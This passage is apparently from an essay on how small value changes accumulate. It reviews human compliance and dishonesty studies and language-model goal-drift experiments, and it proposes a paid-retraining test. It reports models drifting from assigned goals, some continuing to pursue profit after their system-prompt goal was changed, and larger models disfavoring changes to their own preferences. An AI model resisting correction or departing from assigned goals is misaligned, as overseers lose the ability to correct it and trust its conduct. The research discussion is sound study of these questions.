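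But a small change in weight can make a large difference in behavior. A Case A collector that starts at 0.51 needs to move only 0.02 to make 100 pens instead of 100 stamps. It is safer to limit how much the agent would lose, as measured by its starting values. This limit would still allow the switch at 0.51, because that collector would lose little, but it would stop a pure stamp collector from crossing the midpoint.

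Any limit on the total change also restricts the designer, who may discover that the weight on stamps should have been 0.50. The designer could exempt approved corrections and measure later changes from the corrected weight. But if every approved correction resets the starting point, 98 small corrections can replace the agent's goal without anyone approving the whole change. This could happen even without a thief, if each group of developers compared its new version only with the previous one.

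The designer can avoid this by keeping the original record and comparing every new version with both the original and the previous version. A small total change from the original might need one person's approval, while a large one might need approval from several people who hold separate keys. A thief with one key could then make only a small total change, however many steps they took. The developers could still correct a serious mistake by approving the correction together.

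## What experiments show about gradual change in people and language models

The stamp collector's values are a number that a buyer can change and a designer can check. Experimenters have to infer a person's values from what the person says and does, and the same is largely true of language models. This makes it hard to tell a change in values from a change in habits, beliefs or circumstances. Most experiments on gradual change also offer subjects nothing in exchange for changing.

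### Small requests before large ones

In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested whether people who grant a small favor become more likely to grant a large one. In their first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he asked to send five or six men to their homes for two hours to list the products in their cupboards. About 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who heard only the large request.

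In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17 percent of people agreed if nobody had approached them before. The rate was 76 percent if a different person had earlier asked them to display a small sign about safe driving, and nearly half if the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful.

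The petition gave nobody a reason to care more about road safety, so a change in values is a less likely explanation. People may instead have come to see themselves as people who help with good causes. The experiments measured only what people agreed to do, and nobody received anything for agreeing.

Later studies found a much weaker effect. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), which combined the results of many experiments, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, roughly equivalent to raising agreement from 42 to 58 percent. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment in two countries. The method worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

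Payment seems to weaken the effect further. The 1984 analysis found that success depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, and Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* lists incentives among the conditions under which the method fails. A possible reason is that a woman who answers a survey may conclude that she is a helpful person, unless she was paid $20 and can attribute her answer to the money. But if people infer their own character this way, a more demanding first favor should have a larger effect, and the 1984 analysis did not find that. Burger's *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999) identifies six processes that can contribute to the effect, including commitment and a wish to be consistent.

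The stamp collector doesn't need any of these processes, because the buyer changes its weight directly. But paying people for the first step may remove part of what makes the second easier.

### Lies that grow and bribes that don't

Lying for money at least brings the liar a benefit at each step. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues showed 55 people pictures of jars of pennies and had them advise a partner on how much money each jar held. Overstating the amount would benefit the participant in some blocks of 60 rounds, and the partner at the participant's expense in others. To learn what participants really thought the jars held, the researchers included a block in which honest advice was best for both people.

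When overstating benefited the participants, they did it more and more as the rounds went on, whether their partner gained or lost by it. When overstating would have cost the participants money, they gave honest advice on average, and this didn't change over time. In a second experiment with 25 people, participants also lied when it helped their partner and didn't affect themselves, but these lies didn't grow significantly, so tiredness or practice probably doesn't explain the growth in the selfish lies.

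Sharot's team also scanned the brains of 25 participants, focusing on a region, mostly in the amygdala, that is linked to emotion. As the rounds went on, this region responded less to selfish lies of a given size, and a larger drop in the response predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Sharot's explanation is that lying feels bad at first, which holds people back, but the feeling fades with repetition. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who did not take part, told Scientific American that the brain results need to be replicated in a larger sample. His caution carries extra weight because research on dishonesty has had trouble with replication.

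If feeling bad is part of what keeps people from lying, each lie makes the next one easier, much as each trade makes the stamp collector less attached to its stamps. But the participants may have disapproved of lying as much at the end as at the beginning and only felt less bad about doing it. They also received money for lying, not for becoming more comfortable with it, and nobody was leading them toward bigger lies. They could have told the biggest ones in the first round.

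*The slippery slope* (2015) reports four studies in which small indiscretions gradually led to larger ones. It attributes this escalation to moral disengagement, in which people excuse conduct that would otherwise trouble them. Participants were less likely to escalate if the experimenters had first put them in a cautious frame of mind.

None of this shows that small steps lead people further than a single large one would. Köbis and colleagues compared the two in a bidding game where players could bribe a public official, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. Some players could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then pay for a vacation, which gave them an advantage in every later round. Others could go straight to the large bribe.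 The total cost was the same, but players were much more likely to give the large bribe when they could do it in one step.

This is the opposite of what the stamp collector does. Perhaps a bribe of any size feels wrong by some fixed amount, so two bribes feel worse than one. This would be like a fixed penalty for every change in the collector's values. The players' values also had little chance to change between the banquet and the vacation, and nobody was trying to change them.

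### Goals that models receive in a prompt

Developers usually give a language model agent its goal in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads first. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models would keep to such a goal. Each model managed a fictional investment firm's portfolio, with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different stocks.

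In one set of runs, the model traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that favored the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. In another, the model had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and Arike and colleagues then observed the model for 10 more.

The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline that had no pressure and no temporary goal. If the model put 80 percent of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, its drift score was 0.2. They also measured drift through inaction, where a model failed to sell the stocks it had bought for the temporary goal.

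| Model | Drift under pressure, with profit as the goal and a plain prompt | After a temporary goal, with an emphatic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | bought few wrong stocks but often kept old ones |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | substantial drift after 16 quarters |

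When reducing emissions was the goal, scores with the plain prompt ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 under pressure. An emphatic prompt, which told the model that this was its one and only goal, nearly eliminated drift under pressure alone. This suggests Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't lost its goal in the runs where it scored above 0.9. It may have read the plain prompt as allowing for other concerns.

The drift after a temporary goal seems to have a different cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such responses. The models seemed to continue the pattern of what they had apparently done before, although Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive.

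The stamp collector's successor stops making stamps because its utility function has changed. In these experiments, nobody offered the models anything in exchange for changing, and nothing inside them changed during a run. The goal and the history are both text, so a model restarted without the history starts without the drift. When asked at the end what it was pursuing, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, but that answer came from the same text.

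In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift under 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

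When other models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had followed a temporary goal for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the stocks GPT-4o mini had bought. The assigned goal stayed in the prompt throughout, so these models had something like an anchor, but an anchor helps only if the agent checks both its own actions and the holdings it inherited against it.

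The same tendency to continue past behavior can make a model harder to correct. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before it acts was much better at switching to the new goal.

In a simulated emergency room, models were assigned the goal of putting insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Many people would call drift toward treating the sickest first an improvement, but the experiment counted it as a failure because it departed from the assigned goal.

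Values from training can also pull a model away from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and told them to favor one value over another. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke an instruction to favor efficiency over security when its surroundings encouraged security, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely drifted from security toward efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy under pressure.

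Training seems to pull GPT-5 mini back toward security, so changes in the other direction would not accumulate. A buyer might have to keep paying to maintain the model's new values, or change the training.

### What models prefer about their own preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) studies preferences that models have when no prompt assigns them. It fits a utility function to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes, then adds new outcomes, which are futures where one of the model's preferences has reversed. The *severity* of a reversal is the gap between the two original scores. If the function scores one outcome at 3 and another at 1, a reversal that makes the model prefer the second has a severity of 3 − 1 = 2.

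*Utility Engineering* then calculates a corrigibility score, which is the correlation between how severe a reversal is and how much utility the model gives it. A lower score means that the model tends to dislike severe reversals more than mild ones. Larger models had lower scores, so they were less willing to accept large changes to their preferences. The paper notes that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

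The result fits the second premise, that an agent loses little from a small enough change, but it doesn't show whether splitting a large change into smaller ones would reduce the total loss. Splitting would reduce it only if the model's dislike grew faster than severity, as the collector's loss does in Case B, and a correlation is a poor test of this.

The method also covers only reversals, but the buyer's first offer in Case A weakens the collector's preference for stamps without reversing it. And the method measures attitudes toward changes that nobody makes or pays for.

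*Utility Engineering* also estimates how much of one good a model would exchange for another. A logarithmic curve, the form of utility in Case B, often fits well. Researchers could use a similar method to estimate how much of some good would make up for a change in preferences.

### Agents that edit their own descriptions

Some agents can rewrite part of the text that guides them. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each had a different personality, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, and a written profile of its values, moral boundaries and goals. Once an agent had stored enough important memories, it could revise a second copy of its profile. The original never changed, and the agent saw both versions when making decisions.

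Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the three runs that Ng and colleagues break down by type of agent, no type ended with fewer boundaries than it started with. The agents mostly added boundaries rather than removing them, even under scarcity that might have weakened their scruples.

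Few agents revised anything, partly because many died of thirst first. In separate, shorter runs, five of 25 agents changed their profiles when reflection was easy to trigger, and one did when it required many more memories. Ng and colleagues caution that a change in a profile doesn't show a change in lasting values or in actions. If a ruthless character adds a scruple, that may only reflect Claude's training, and seeing two profiles side by side may suggest that some change is expected.

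*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tests what happens when someone reverses an edit to an agent's self-description. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description that called for careful reasoning. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, then had the agent work with users who rewarded speed. The agent decided which interactions to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

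Another model rated the agent's decisiveness on five tasks, such as whether to release an urgent software fix. The rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the change therefore remained:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A designer who compared only the written descriptions would have concluded that the agent was back to normal. Even so, the agent's values may never have changed. It had learned from its memories that its users liked quick answers, and an agent that had always wanted to please its users would act on that information. Tallam didn't test an agent that had gathered such memories under the original description, which would have helped to show whether the agent's values had changed or it was only acting on new information. The experiment was also small and used one family of models.

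No one paid the agents in either experiment for changing, and in Tallam's the agent didn't choose the new description.

### A test with real offers

None of these experiments offers a person or a model a benefit for accepting a series of small changes in values. A test of the chain would need to do that and compare the series with a single offer of the same total size.

Suppose a model controls a real donation fund of $10,000, which it divides between libraries and parks. It gives 90 percent to libraries, and its choices with funds of different sizes fit the utility function in Case B. The experimenters offer to enlarge the fund if the model agrees to retraining that will change how it divides the money. They test three groups of identical copies:

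- **One offer:** The fund doubles if the model accepts a change from 90 percent for libraries to 10 percent.
- **A chain:** The model receives eight offers, one at a time. Each enlarges the fund by about 9 percent in return for lowering the share for libraries by 10 points. Eight such increases also double the fund.
- **An announced chain:** The model receives the same eight offers but knows from the beginning that they are coming.

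After each acceptance, the experimenters retrain the model and make the next offer in a new conversation, so the model judges the offer by its new preferences and can't continue a pattern of saying yes. In the announced chain, they also tell it how many offers remain.

The formula for Case B implies that the whole change is worth accepting only if the fund grows to 5.8 times its size, so the first group should refuse. Each step in the chain requires an increase of at most about 4.5 percent, so a model that considers each offer separately should accept all eight. A model would do best by its starting values if it accepted two offers and refused the rest, and a model in the third group should do roughly that if it predicts its successors correctly.

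The retraining is probably feasible. *Utility Engineering* reports that training Llama-3.1-8B toward the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with them from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Moving a preference by exactly 10 points would be harder, so the experimenters would have to measure the model's divisions after each round and adjust the next offer.

The experimenters would also have to rule out plain obedience. Developers train some models to accept retraining, and such a model might agree no matter what it is offered. The experimenters could check this by sometimes offering nothing in return. They should also retrain some copies on an unrelated preference, in case retraining itself makes a model more agreeable.

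As another check, the experimenters could show each offer to a saved copy of the original model and ask whether it would want its successor to accept. By the original model's values, the third step is worth taking only for an increase of about 12 percent, so it should approve the first two offers and reject the third. If it approved all eight, the change in values would not explain why the retrained models had accepted them.

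The same copy could judge the outcome. After eight trades the fund holds $20,000, of which $2,000 goes to libraries. If the original model's preferences match Case B, it should consider this no better than having about $3,450 to divide as it likes.
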